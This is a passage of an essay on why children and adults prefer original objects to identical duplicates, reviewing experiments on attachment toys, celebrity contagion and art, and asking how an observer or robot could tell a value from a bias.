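The value reading easily fits the results with bedtime toys. On this reading, children care about their history with the toy, and the comparison toys have less of one. It also explains why a child would choose the old toy for herself and the new one for the researcher, who has no history with either. It fits less well when the child has owned the toy for only a minute, unless a minute is enough history to care about. The Queen's goblet doesn't clearly support it either, because a child who says the goblet is worth more may be reporting what other people would pay.

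The false-belief reading fits the same results only if the child believes her bedtime toy has a quality that the machine fails to copy, that a merely liked toy lacks, and that matters to her but not to the researcher. Softness meets none of these conditions, but a mind might meet all of them if the child thinks that the toy knows her and that a copy would be a stranger.

There is some evidence that children think this way. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed five- and six-year-olds the machine appearing to copy a live hamster. Scientific American reports that most thought physical traits such as a broken tooth carried over, while about half doubted that the memories did. When the experimenters introduced the hamster by name, about 70 percent had doubts. The children thought the machine more likely to copy the events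 recorded in a digital camera than the hamster's memories, so they did not simply assume that a machine misses whatever is hidden inside.

Children may think that toys, like hamsters, have memories. Gelman and Echelbarger describe an experiment with two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls, only one of which was in the room while a child drew a picture. Four- and five-year-olds said that the other doll did not know what the child had drawn. Many children also believe that they named their attachment object themselves, and a name strengthened the doubts about Dax. None of these experiments tested whether the children who credit a toy with memories are the ones who refuse a copy, and some children may have been playing along with a pretense. The explanation is also less plausible for the rabbit's owner, an adult who presumably does not think that the rabbit remembers the hospital.

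The children may instead hold a simpler false belief, that the machine makes small mistakes. A child might risk getting a slightly wrong copy of a toy she merely likes but not of one she needs to fall asleep. The same mild doubt would then produce both groups' choices, and it would be reasonable in a child who had only just seen the machine. Hood thinks accuracy isn't the issue. In a remark quoted by the University of Bristol, he said that people would still prefer the original if a machine copied a favorite object down to the atomic level. He may be right, but no experiment has used such a machine.

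The endowment effect, the obvious reflex to cite on the decision-error reading, can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, because the children in the comparison group owned their toys too and most of them gave those up for the supposed copy. The explanation works only if the reflex also grows stronger with use, perhaps because a child who has reached for the same bear every night reaches for it again in the laboratory. The Queen's goblet never belonged to the child, so a separate reflex would have to explain that case, possibly a tendency to place a higher value on anything connected with someone famous.

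### Which further choices would help

A researcher could separate some of these explanations by varying what the child believes or is used to. If children refuse because they believe the toy has a mind, they should refuse a copy of a bear more often than a copy of a blanket, which has no face and seldom seems to have a mind. If they refuse out of nightly habit, a child who has slept with the supposed copy for a month should start refusing to give it back. If the child still asks for the original after that month, that would be evidence against habit. A child's preference for the copy would be harder to interpret, because by then the copy has a month of history with the child.

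Other experiments would only measure the preference more precisely. A researcher could find out how many stickers a child will give up to keep the original, at what age that number peaks, and whether it is higher for bears than for rabbits. These results would help predict the next child's choice and estimate the bonus *h*, but they would not show whether *h* belongs in the child's reward function or in her planner.

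Even the more useful experiments rule out only one belief or reflex at a time. A child who passed them all would be in the same position as the woman who accepts the laboratory report and still keeps her rabbit. An observer who still suspected a mistake would need a test of bias that does not depend on finding a particular cause.

### Looking for incoherence

The natural test is whether the preference is coherent. One standard requirement is *transitivity*, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A person who violates it can lose money to a *money pump*. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a trader one cent to swap his drink for one he prefers. He starts with tea, pays to swap it for juice, pays to swap the juice for coffee, and pays to swap the coffee for tea. He now has the drink he started with and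 three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Nobody can exploit the rabbit's owner this way. She will give up at most 0.3 to have the original instead of the duplicate, and she won't part with the original for less than 0.3, so a trader who buys it from her and sells it back at that price earns nothing. He could swap the two rabbits while she is out and charge her for the "return" of the original, but he could cheat a buyer of gold in the same way. The fraud relies on her ignorance and doesn't show that her preferences are inconsistent.

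The coherence of her choices does not support the value reading either. The value pair and the bias pair produce the same choices, so whether those choices are transitive cannot show which pair is correct. A bias that always pushes in the same direction by the same amount makes a person's choices as consistent as a value would.

An ownership reflex is harder to classify. A child who keeps whichever car she is given, red or blue, seems to have reversed her preference between them. She still can't be money-pumped, because she refuses to trade. And if the options are described as "the car that is mine" and "the car that is not," she chooses the same one both times. Whether she is inconsistent therefore depends on how the observer describes her options.

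### People who enjoy the trades

Even a successful money pump would not prove irrationality. A reader who commented on Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* pointed out that someone might enjoy making the choices. The man with the tea may like swapping drinks and think a cent is a fair price for each swap. A reward function can describe him by rewarding the swap itself. He ends each round with the same drink and less money, but he has paid for something he enjoys, like a person who buys a carousel ride.

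The commenter also reversed the example. A person's repeated purchases of a product would look like a money pump to an observer who did not know she enjoyed it. The owner's repair bills could look the same to someone who sees no point in keeping an old toy, because she pays every year to fix a split seam and has the same rabbit as before.

Most people would still say that the man with the tea is making a mistake, and they are probably right, since hardly anyone enjoys losing money on trades that lead back to where they started. But that is a judgment about what people care about. The commenter concluded that such judgments require psychology and cannot be made from a person's policy alone.

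### A theory of what doesn't matter

Armstrong explains in the post why the coherence test fails. He prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody calls this inconsistent, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. People call a change in behavior irrational when it follows a change in circumstances that should have made no difference. So an observer must decide which situations count as the same before applying transitivity. Armstrong concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter", or about what shouldn't matter.

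Let O be the original rabbit with the repair done for free, O − *f* the same rabbit after she has paid a fee *f*, and D the free duplicate. She prefers O to O − *f* because she would rather not pay, and she prefers O − *f* to D. This ranking is coherent. If an observer adds the premise that O and D are equally good because they differ only in history, D must rank level with O and therefore above O − *f*, which contradicts her choice of O − *f* over D. Her choices have not changed, so the incoherence comes from the observer's premise.

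Published descriptions sometimes rest on the unstated premise that an object's history cannot affect what it is worth to its owner. Hartley, Fisher and Fletcher write that typically developing children "over-value" their toys relative to identical copies, and they call the autistic children's approach "economically-rational." Those words are right if the premise is true, but if history can affect an object's worth to its owner, the two groups have different preferences and neither has made an error.

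Children treat an object's history as relevant when they judge what is fair. McEwan, Pesowski and Friedman (2016), in *Identical but not interchangeable*, ran three experiments with 312 preschoolers. In one, a character took another's property, and the children said that the victim could take her own object back but could not take an identical one that belonged to the culprit. Adults tend to agree, and few would call this a bias. Two objects with the same qualities can evidently differ in a way that matters. History may not matter in the same way to how much someone should *want* a toy, but anyone who wants to exclude it there needs a further reason.

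### Random numbers, insults and an audience

Armstrong uses three versions of the anchoring effect to illustrate how people decide what matters. In the ordinary version, people in a calm room hear a random number and then offer more for a product if the number was high. He has never heard anyone argue that people value paying prices close to random numbers, and he counts the effect as a bias. In the second version, the seller either insults or compliments the buyer. He would bet that buyers pay more after a compliment, though he reports no experiment. The third version is the same as the second, except that the buyer knows the whole exchange, including the price, will be broadcast to the world.

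In all three cases, something unrelated to the product changes the price. Armstrong nevertheless calls the response to a public insult perfectly rational and places the response to a private one somewhere between rational and biased. His explanation is that people understand themselves through stories with a few large emotions, such as shame and joy. Behavior that fits such a story counts as a preference, while a small, isolated inclination counts as a quirk or compulsion that a person could lose without becoming someone else.

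An experiment with children's possessions comes close to his second version. In *Toys are me* (2015), Diesendruck and Perez raised and lowered five-year-olds' sense of their own worth. According to Scientific American's *Why We Become So Attached to Our Belongings*, they rigged computer games so that each child won one and lost another. After each game, an adult asked whether the child would lend a favorite belonging to another child for one night. Boosting the children's self-worth made them more willing to part with the favorite, but not with ordinary things. This effect could be interpreted as anchoring, since the result of a game has nothing to do with a dinosaur T-shirt. But it is also easy to sympathize with a child who has just lost and wants to keep his favorite shirt close.

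The rabbit's owner probably has a value by Armstrong's criterion, because her attachment is part of a story about her childhood and her illness. A liking for a toy that an experimenter handed over a minute ago isn't part of any story. Many people would agree about both cases, which gives the criterion some support. But the criterion also makes the verdict depend on the stories a person has available. A woman who thinks of herself as unsentimental might keep her rabbit just as stubbornly but call the habit a silly quirk. Armstrong concedes that people's stories are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

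Before a robot can use coherence to judge the rabbit's owner, it needs a normative assumption about whether history may count as a relevant difference between two objects. If history may not count, her preference is a bias, and so is every other preference for an original over a perfect duplicate, however steady or heartfelt. If history may count, the robot still has to find out whether she cares about the rabbit's past, because she may be keeping the rabbit out of habit.

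## Celebrity belongings and the effect of washing them

Psychologists have also studied adults who pay for an object's history. Some think that people who buy a film star's old sweater mistakenly believe that something of the star is still in it. If these psychologists are right, the buyers are paying for a quality the sweater doesn't have, so an observer can classify their preference as a bias without deciding whether it is reasonable to value an object for its history.

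The supposed mistake is *contagion*, which Newman and Bloom (2014), in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, define as the belief that a person's immaterial qualities or essence can pass into an object through physical contact. Late nineteenth-century anthropologists described similar beliefs about a "soul" or "mana" that spreads by touch. Carol Nemeroff, Paul Rozin and colleagues later studied the idea with everyday things such as sweaters. People avoided a sweater worn by someone they disliked and were drawn to one worn by someone they found attractive.

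### Touch, fame and price

Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, compared contagion with two other explanations for why people buy celebrities' possessions, and found both incomplete. The object might remind the buyer of the celebrity, or the buyer might hope to resell it. If buyers only wanted a pleasant reminder, the belongings of hated people should be worthless, yet one of Hitler's cars sold for almost five million pounds. The hope of resale can't fully explain the demand either, because the next buyer must also have some reason to want the object.

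In Newman and colleagues' first experiment, 245 people each named a living person who was very moral, very immoral or a mixture of both. Some had to name a celebrity and others someone they knew. They then imagined owning that person's sweater, watch and gloves. In *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, a plan for repeating the study, Chan, Jin and colleagues calculated effect sizes that the original paper had left out. The owner's morality accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how much participants valued the objects, and fame for about 5 percent. Morality also accounted for 39 percent of the variation in their desire for contact, while fame accounted for 61 percent of the variation in how much demand they expected from others. Newman and colleagues took the results as support for contagion because participants' valuations followed morality, as their desire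 for contact did.

But the "contagion" score came from two questions about how much participants would like to hug the person or shake hands, and how much they would like to hold the object. Neither question measures whether participants believe that anything passes from owner to object, so Chan and colleagues renamed the measure "desire for physical contact". Someone who admires a nurse may want to shake her hand and own her gloves without believing that the gloves contain part of her. Wanting to hold the gloves is also so similar to wanting to own them that the two scores were bound to be correlated.

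The second experiment, with 455 people, came close to offering a choice between an original and a duplicate. Participants named a celebrity they deeply admired or despised, then rated how willing they would be to buy that celebrity's sweater compared with an identical used sweater from someone else. They rated it again after learning more about it. Some read that the sweater had been one of the celebrity's favorites, and others that the celebrity had never opened the box it came in. For admired celebrities, this difference in contact accounted for 13 percent of the variation in willingness to buy. For despised ones, the effect ran the other way but was so small, at 2 percent, that it could be chance. Learning that demand was high made people more willing to buy in both cases.

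But apart from touch, a favorite sweater was also a larger part of the celebrity's life than an unopened one, so a buyer who cares about history would prefer it too. The result also still needs an independent check. Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication, and they plan to recruit 1,200 people for their own study. PCI RR, which reviews research plans before data collection, has accepted their proposal in principle.

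For their 2014 paper, Newman and Bloom used auction prices for 1,297 items connected with John F. Kennedy, 288 with Marilyn Monroe and 489 with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*. Three people who did not know the hypothesis rated how much each owner had probably touched each item. Kennedy would have handled a fork more often than a wall decoration, for example. The higher the rating, the further Kennedy's and Monroe's things sold above the auction house's estimate, while Madoff's showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. The pattern disappeared above $10,000, where most items were jewelry. These prices are ambiguous in the same way as the favorite sweater, because the things people touch most are usually those they use in daily life.

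### What washing removes

Another experiment by Newman and Bloom seems to remove the ambiguity. They asked 435 people what they would bid for a sweater that had belonged to a celebrity they admired or despised. Some were told that professionals had sterilized it, some that other people had handled it on its way to the auction house, and some that the buyer could never resell it. For an admired celebrity, sterilizing the sweater lowered bids by 14.5 percent, the ban on resale lowered them by 8.9 percent, and handling made almost no difference. For a despised celebrity, sterilizing raised bids by 17.2 percent and handling raised them by 9.4 percent.

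Sterilizing a sweater that Monroe wore does not change the fact that she wore it, and the sweater can remind a fan of her as well as before. A buyer who paid only for its history should therefore bid the same amount after the cleaning. Buyers must have been paying the missing 14.5 percent for something the cleaning removed. If they thought it removed Monroe's essence, they were paying for something the sweater never contained.

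But cleaning also removes real traces, such as sweat, skin cells and perhaps some perfume. A fan may want these because they came from Monroe, while knowing that they will do nothing for him. Similarly, a widower can leave his wife's pillowcase unwashed without thinking that it has any power, and his wish to keep it that way need not be irrational. A fan who wants the traces has a good reason to bid less for a clean sweater, because washing has removed part of what he wanted.

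Marchak and Hall (2017), in *Transforming Celebrity Objects*, asked people to judge celebrities' possessions after changes to their parts or material. The objects kept their extra value only if they were made of material the celebrity had touched directly. Marchak and Hall conclude that people think of essence as a residue on the object rather than a germ that could spread to new parts, but a person who wanted actual residue would give the same answers.

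The wish for traces explains other results less well. People bid more for a despised celebrity's sweater, such as Madoff's, after it was moved to an auction house, although the move would not remove the celebrity's skin cells. This result may be partly chance, because the 435 participants were split among at least six combinations of celebrity and treatment. Chan and colleagues also describe research on serial numbers, which found that early pressings of the Beatles' *White Album* sell for more than later ones, even though about three million copies exist and a low number does not mean that a Beatle touched the record. Buyers might believe that some influence spreads without touch, or they might just like owning an early copy.

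Resale might also explain part of the washing effect. Participants could have guessed that other collectors would pay less for a sterilized sweater and lowered their own bids. The resale ban applied to a different group, so it does not rule out this explanation. A group bidding on a sterilized sweater that it could not resell would have helped test it.

### One price, two unknowns

Suppose a fan would pay $100 for Monroe's sweater unwashed and $85.50 for it washed. Let *q* be the probability he gives to the idea that wearing it unwashed will pass on some of her charm, *b* what that charm would be worth to him, and *t* what the traces are worth to him for their own sake. The washing then costs him

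*q* × *b* + *t* = $14.50.

Three fans with different beliefs and values can fit this equation and make the same bids. The first thinks there is an even chance of gaining charm from the sweater and values that charm at $29. The second thinks the chance is one in ten but values the charm at $145. Neither cares about the traces themselves. The third doesn't expect to gain any charm but values the traces at $14.50. Correcting the first two fans' beliefs would make them indifferent to the washing, but the third has no mistaken belief to correct.

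Rawat and Rust describe the general problem in their survey of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs from behavior. A model of a person's choices over time has to include her rewards, how much she discounts the future, and what she believes will follow each action. Her behavior doesn't provide enough information to determine all of these. Even with two states and two actions, their formula gives 11 unknown quantities, while the policy supplies only two numbers. Some of the 11 are redundant because probabilities must add up to one, but there are still far too many for the policy to determine.

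Economists often resolve this ambiguity by assuming *rational expectations*, that is, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Applied to the fans, it sets *q* to zero, because the sweater passes on no charm, and attributes the whole $14.50 to the traces. Every fan is then classified as having a value, including the two who believe in the charm.

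A researcher can also assume that the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers could reasonably assume that a player wants to win, so they set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. A researcher who took the same approach to the fans might assume that nobody wants old sweat for its own sake. This assumption sets *t* to zero and attributes the whole $14.50 to a belief in the charm, which implies that every fan made a mistake.

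Psychologists make this kind of assumption when they label the same kind of valuation magical thinking in one paper and a cultural value in another. *Would you spend $959,500 on an old guitar?*, a Yale Daily News article about the 2011 paper, says that people act as if Eric Clapton were contagious and reached them through his guitars, but a person can act that way without believing it. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* reports that Americans placed more value than Indians did on objects that had been in contact with particular people. It attributes this to collectivist cultures focusing less on the individual, which is a claim about what people care about.

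### Choices that reveal mistakes

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), the economists Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices alone can never show what makes a person better off, even if she makes no mistakes. How happy she is with an outcome may depend on what else she could have chosen. In their most extreme example, a woman would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option, yet she chooses cake whenever she can get it. Letting her choose whether to have the cake option wouldn't reveal this, because that choice would itself give her a way to avoid death, which she dislikes having. Everyone dismisses this story, but only on the basis of common sense, since her choices are consistent with it.

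A person who always shares may enjoy giving, or may give only because refusing would make her feel guilty. If guilt is the reason, she would be happier if nobody gave her the chance to share. Similarly, one fan may bid on every Monroe sweater because he loves owning them, and another because he feels disloyal whenever he lets one go. The second fan would be better off if the auctions stopped, but he bids just as eagerly as the first.

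Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, write *h*(*x*|*X*) for a person's happiness when she picks *x* from a set of options *X*. If she is rational and picks *x* over *y*, then *h*(*x*|*X*) is greater than *h*(*y*|*X*). But her choice does not show how *h*(*x*|*X*) compares with *h*(*y*|*Y*), her happiness when she picks *y* from a different set *Y*. Economists can make that comparison because they usually assume that happiness with a thing doesn't depend on the other options. Kőszegi and Rabin's argument applies even to someone known to be perfectly rational, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on not knowing how rational the person is.

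They argue that choices can still reveal both a person's preferences and her mistakes if economists add reasonable assumptions. Suppose a woman bets on a fair coin that has just come up heads three times. One bet pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She takes the second, although it pays less on average. After three tails she makes the reverse mistake, and with no earlier flips she takes the better bet. If she values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, she must think that tails is more likely than heads after three heads. This belief that the other side is "due" is called the gambler's fallacy.

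Her mistake also helps explain less obvious choices. After three heads, she prefers a gamble that gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. An observer who thought she understood coins would wonder why she turned down the extra fruit. But she expects tails, so she chose the gamble she thinks will bring oranges, which she evidently prefers. As Kőszegi and Rabin put it, her behavior reveals her preferences but does not carry them out.

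A similar test could work for some beliefs about contagion. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that people expect to perform better in sport with equipment a star athlete has touched. A researcher could offer a player bets on whether he will score higher with a champion's racket than with an identical one. Almost everyone wants to win a bet, so the odds the player accepts would show how much he expects the racket to help. The researcher could then work out how much of what the player would pay for the racket depends on that expectation.

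Beliefs about Monroe's sweater are harder to test because no score measures charm. Some fans may also believe in an essence with no detectable effects, and a bet about that could never be settled. The sweater's price can't replace the bet. The coin example works because a dollar is worth the same after heads as after tails. Using the price in the same way would require assuming that the sweater is worth the same washed or unwashed, which someone who wants traces of Monroe would deny.

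Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that some rational explanation can fit any behavior that looks like a mistake. The woman with the coin, for example, might simply enjoy betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject such an explanation when it is psychologically odd and applies to little else, whereas the gambler's fallacy predicts new cases in advance. This standard is sensible, but it does little to rule out the explanation that a fan wants physical traces of a celebrity. People also keep locks of hair and unwashed pillowcases, so the fan's wish is neither odd nor limited to one case.

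### Correcting the belief

The obvious next step is to ask fans what they believe, correct any mistakes, and see whether they still want the unwashed sweater. The questionnaires that Chan and colleagues reproduce do not include this test. They include a scale of sensitivity to contagion, on which participants say, for example, whether they would refuse soup stirred with a used but thoroughly washed flyswatter even if they were hungry. This measures an aversion, which a person can have without any belief about the soup.

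In a better experiment, each participant would first bid on one washed and one unwashed sweater, with resale forbidden for both. The researcher would then ask how likely it is that an unwashed sweater passes on anything of its former owner. Half the participants would next see evidence against this, perhaps a blind trial in which wearers felt and acted the same in washed and unwashed sweaters. The other half would read an equally long text about wool. Everyone would then answer the question and bid again.

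Suppose the gap between the two bids starts at $14.50. If the corrected group stops believing in the essence and its gap falls to zero, while the other group's gap stays the same, the belief seems to explain the whole gap. If the corrected group's gap falls only to $10, the belief explains $4.50, and the rest comes from a value, a reflex or some belief the researcher missed. If participants still believe in the essence after the correction, their bids do not show what they would want without that belief.

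These conclusions require three assumptions. One is that people report their beliefs accurately. A fan may be too embarrassed to admit that he thinks Monroe is somehow in the wool, or he may invent an answer for the researcher because he has never considered the matter. He may also half believe it, in a way that no percentage captures. Bets would encourage honesty, but only about beliefs that can be shown to be wrong.

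The experiment also assumes that the correction changes only the fan's belief. A fan who has just read about skin cells may find the sweater disgusting, or may feel foolish and lower his bid to look sensible. The comparison group's lecture on wool would not have these effects, so it does not solve the problem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the researcher wants to change a belief inside the planner and leave the reward function alone. If the lesson also changes what the fan wants, the researcher cannot distinguish his new bid from one that changed only because a mistake was corrected.

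The remaining assumption is that only the preferences people would have with true beliefs count. This is often hard to dispute. A man who buys a brass ring because he thinks it is gold wanted gold, and a friend who tells him the truth before he pays helps him get what he wants. The Monroe fan who pays for charm is in a similar position. But a widow might believe that her husband's coat still holds something of him. If someone talked her out of that belief, she might give the coat away and be lonelier. The assumption implies that she should have given it away all along, even though she was happier keeping it and might have refused the correction if asked.

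It is also unclear how much of the truth a person needs to know. The fan could learn that essences do not exist, but he could also learn what Monroe thought of her admirers, or how little he will care about the sweater in ten years. Any of these facts might change his bid. Someone has to choose which facts to include in the correction by judging which ones bear on what he really wants, and the experiment cannot show which ones do. If it could, nobody would need to assume that true beliefs matter.

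### Paying without the belief

Some people would probably say at the outset that nothing passes from a wearer to a sweater, and still bid less for the sweater if it had been washed. *Identity Selection and the Social Construction of Birthdays* describes a similar result from Rozin and colleagues, who stirred a pitcher of lemonade with a new, perfectly clean flyswatter. Most people then found the lemonade less appealing, although no one thought the flyswatter carried disease.

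If their denials are sincere, these people are in the same position as the rabbit's owner who accepts the laboratory report, and either a value or a reflex could explain their choices. The reaction to the lemonade looks like a reflex, because a thirsty person who knows the drink is clean gains little by refusing it, and many would be glad to lose the aversion. The widower with the pillowcase would probably not want to lose his attachment, which makes it look more like a value. But an observer who uses this difference as a test has to assume that what people want to want shows what they value, and what people say when asked about this is also part of their policy.

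## A painting and its exact duplicate

People can defend preferring an original painting to its duplicate without claiming that anything of the artist is still in it. They can say that Vermeer had to work out how the light should fall, while a copyist only had to reproduce the result. This reason persuades many people who would find it silly for a fan to bid for Monroe's unwashed sweater.

A painting's history can change its price even when its appearance stays the same. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, recalls *The Disciples at Emmaus*, whose value plummeted when people learned that the forger Van Meegeren, not Vermeer, had painted it. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes the opposite case. A street vendor in New York waited four hours for his first sale, then sold two canvases for $30 each to a buyer who did not know that the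 graffiti artist Banksy had painted them, or that each was worth at least $150,000.

In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) tested two explanations of why people value originals above identical duplicates. One is that people value an original as the result of a unique creative act (*performance*), and the other is that they value it because the artist touched it (*contagion*). The performance explanation draws on the philosopher Denis Dutton, who saw even a painting as the end point of a performance. Each of their five experiments used a story in which someone duplicates an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture.

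### Copies, coincidences and assistants

In one experiment, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same scene. According to Jarrett, half of them read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and the other half read that the second artist had seen the first painting and copied it. Everyone learned that only one of each painting existed. People who read about a coincidence gave the two paintings similar values, while those who read about a copy valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high.

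Both groups judged the same pictures, which were equally rare in both stories, so the difference must come from how the second painting came about. The performance explanation accounts well for the low value of the copy, since a copyist does not have to invent the composition, but less well for the high value of the first painting, because the first artist did the same work in both stories. Perhaps participants took the copying as a sign that the first painting was worth copying.

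In *The duality of art* (2013), Newman reports that people valued an authorized reproduction by the artist's assistant much less than one by the artist himself. Neither reproduction required a new idea, so the difference seems to come from the artist's physical contact with the work, unless people count his second attempt as another performance. The difference did not appear with comparable objects that were not art.

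In the last experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either largely by hand or with machinery. Handwork raised the value of the sculpture considerably but made far less difference to the furniture. In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) quote a further finding that contact with the artist mattered much more when there was one original than when there were 100. Newman adds that contact raised an artwork's value even when the total effort was the same. But a sculptor who shapes a surface by hand makes more of the decisions about it than one who leaves the shaping to a machine, so their performances may differ even when their effort is equal.

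These experiments have the same weakness as the one about the Queen's goblet. Participants estimated what the objects were worth in money, and Liao and colleagues point out that such estimates may reflect what other people would pay.

*Individualism and the Extended-Self* compared Americans and Indians, using a broader measure and a duplicate as exact as the rabbit's. Participants imagined that physicists had built a perfect copying machine, then rated an original and its copy by price, by how much they would like to own each, and by whether each belonged in a museum. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, Americans gave an original painting 76 and its copy 39, while Indians gave them 70 and 57. Both groups also rated a dinosaur bone higher than its copy, the Americans by 84 to 44 and the Indians by 73 to 45. No artist made or touched the bone, so something other than performance or contagion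 must explain why people preferred the original bone.

### Whether the duplicate is the same work

An identical hammer can replace a broken one, but few people would accept an identical stranger in place of their husband. In *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?*, Newman, Bartels and Smith (2014) proposed that people judge artworks somewhat as they judge persons, because they see art as a physical extension of its creator.

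In their first study, 37 undergraduates read about a man who cast an object in plastic and later found it deteriorating. Yale Daily News reports that it was replaced with a duplicate from the same mold, and that some participants were told the object was art and others that it was a tool. According to Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*, participants were less likely to see the duplicate as continuing the original when the object was art, but more likely if the artist had made the duplicate himself. The sample was small, but the result suggests that calling a piece of plastic "art" can change what people accept as a replacement.

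The second study asked 303 adults about a painting called *Dawn*. Fungus had damaged it, so a gallery hired another artist to duplicate it and then destroyed the original. The researchers varied whether the original artist had painted *Dawn* himself or instructed an assistant, whether the design was his own, and whether he considered it one of his finest works or a "sell out" for a hotel lobby. Only the first of these had a strong effect. People were more likely to deny that the duplicate was *Dawn* ("It is a copy, it has no soul," one wrote) if the artist had painted the original himself.

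The performance explanation could still account for this result, even though it made little difference who had thought of the design, because spending several weeks painting a picture is also a performance. The researchers called this condition "contagion," but "execution" would fit equally well. They also asked about identity, not worth, and someone who denies that the duplicate is *Dawn* might be just as happy to have it on the wall. Even the remark about the soul may be a figure of speech for the care the first artist took.

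Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) argue in *The Mind in the Object* that people value an original mainly because its maker expressed something through it and controlled how that expression took shape in that particular object, rather than because of the maker's performance or touch. Their example is *Soda Can*, a marble sculpture by Robin Antar. If Antar made three different clay models and had a machine carve one marble from each, each marble would embody its own expression. If she made only one clay model and the machine carved three marbles from it, all three would repeat the same expression, and people should value each of them less, although Antar would not have carved the marble herself in either case.

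They tested the idea by asking 196 Americans to rate the value of hand-blown wine glasses on a scale from 1 to 9. When the description emphasized shape, participants gave an average of 6.9 if the glasses varied slightly and 5.8 if a special technique made them identical. When it emphasized durability, the order reversed, with averages of 6.0 if durability varied and 6.8 if it did not. People apparently liked variation only where it could express something about the maker.

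Handwork alone cannot explain these ratings, but rarity might, because a glass with its own shape is one of a kind. The researchers answer that rarity no longer predicted value once they controlled for the maker's perceived expression. But one of their three measures of expression was the statement that the maker seemed to have transferred part of their self and personality onto the product. Liao and colleagues used a very similar statement to measure contagion, asking whether a tapestry contained the artist's "true essence." Agreement would therefore count as appreciation of human expression in one study and as magical thinking in the other.

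### Two explanations for one choice

Suppose two collectors each pay $10,000 more for a painting than for its exact duplicate. One says she admires what the artist achieved, and the other says he likes to think of the artist's hand on the canvas. They made the same choice at the same price, but many observers would call her preference a value and his a bias, because her explanation gives a reason for the choice and his sounds like a superstition that caused it.

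Either observer could be wrong about either collector. She may believe that the artist's mastery is visible in the original and missing from the duplicate, which is false if the two match exactly. He may know that nothing passed from the artist's hand into the canvas. If so, he cares about a fact as real as the one she cares about, because the artist touched the original and not the duplicate.

Liao and colleagues also resist the idea that contagion is plainly irrational. They cite the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who defends the "transitivity of touch" and an aesthetic concern for authentic things. They argue that even if magical thinking produces the effect, it does not clearly lead people to misjudge art.

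Their own study suggests that people talk loosely about essence. They surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of six tapestries by Grayson Perry in an English country house. Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer, and a Belgian manufacturer had woven eight copies of each on computer-controlled looms. Visitors nevertheless tended to agree that the tapestries contained Perry's essence. Those given the information about the looms before answering averaged 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those given it afterwards averaged 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is weak because some visitors ignored the order of the pages. Many visitors may have meant only that the tapestries were unmistakably Perry's work, which is true.

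Visitors who agreed more strongly also rated the tapestries' artistic quality higher. Sensing the artist's presence may improve people's opinion of a work, or liking a work may make them more likely to sense the artist's presence.

### History as a reason

The philosopher G. A. Cohen carried the same eraser throughout his academic career. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, quotes Cohen saying he would hate to lose it even if he could have another of precisely the same shape and dingy color. "I want my eraser, with its history," Cohen wrote. "What could be more human than that?" He called this *personal valuing*, or valuing a thing because of its special relation to oneself.

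Cohen also defended *particular valuing*, which is valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for how much value it has. Someone who values a painting this way may keep it even if she could exchange it for a better one. Cohen accepted that this means giving up some value to keep the things that have it. Particular valuing gives us a reason not to burn an original and make a duplicate in its place. But once both paintings exist, both are particular valuable things, so anyone who still prefers the original needs a reason based on its history.

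Matthes doubts that an object's history is enough to make it irreplaceable. Everything has its own history, so if that were enough, nothing could ever be replaced. Yet someone whose umbrella is stolen is happy with a new one. Matthes proposes a stricter definition, on which an object is meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if every candidate substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. We have to say what kind of value is involved before we can tell whether an object's past contributes to it. Without such a justification, he writes, "we merely harbor an unwarranted bias" in favor of certain things.

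According to Matthes, historical objects are valuable because they give us a connection with significant parts of the past that we could not otherwise have. By this standard, the rabbit's owner has a reason to keep her rabbit, because it connects her with her stay in the hospital and the duplicate does not. Matthes adds that an object need not be irreplaceable to have historical value. If the owner had taken two rabbits to the hospital, either might connect her with that time, and both would be worth keeping.

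In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford finds it hard to defend the common claim that an original is valuable because it is unique. A factory fault might produce the world's only toothbrush shaped like a corkscrew, but nobody would treasure it for that. If uniqueness only adds value to things that are already valuable, we would have some reason to destroy all but one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius violins, since the last one would become unique. Bradford thinks we have no such reason.

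A defender could reply that uniqueness adds very little value, far less than is lost with the other violins. But so little value would not explain why we should protect the last Stradivarius so much more carefully than we now protect any of the 650. Bradford concludes that being different from other things does not make a violin more valuable, and that a second kind of uniqueness matters instead. It belongs to things that nobody could bring about again, and it makes their value irreplaceable.

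Once a painting has an exact duplicate, neither object has the first kind of uniqueness, because each matches the other. If anything about the original is still unrepeatable, that must be its past.

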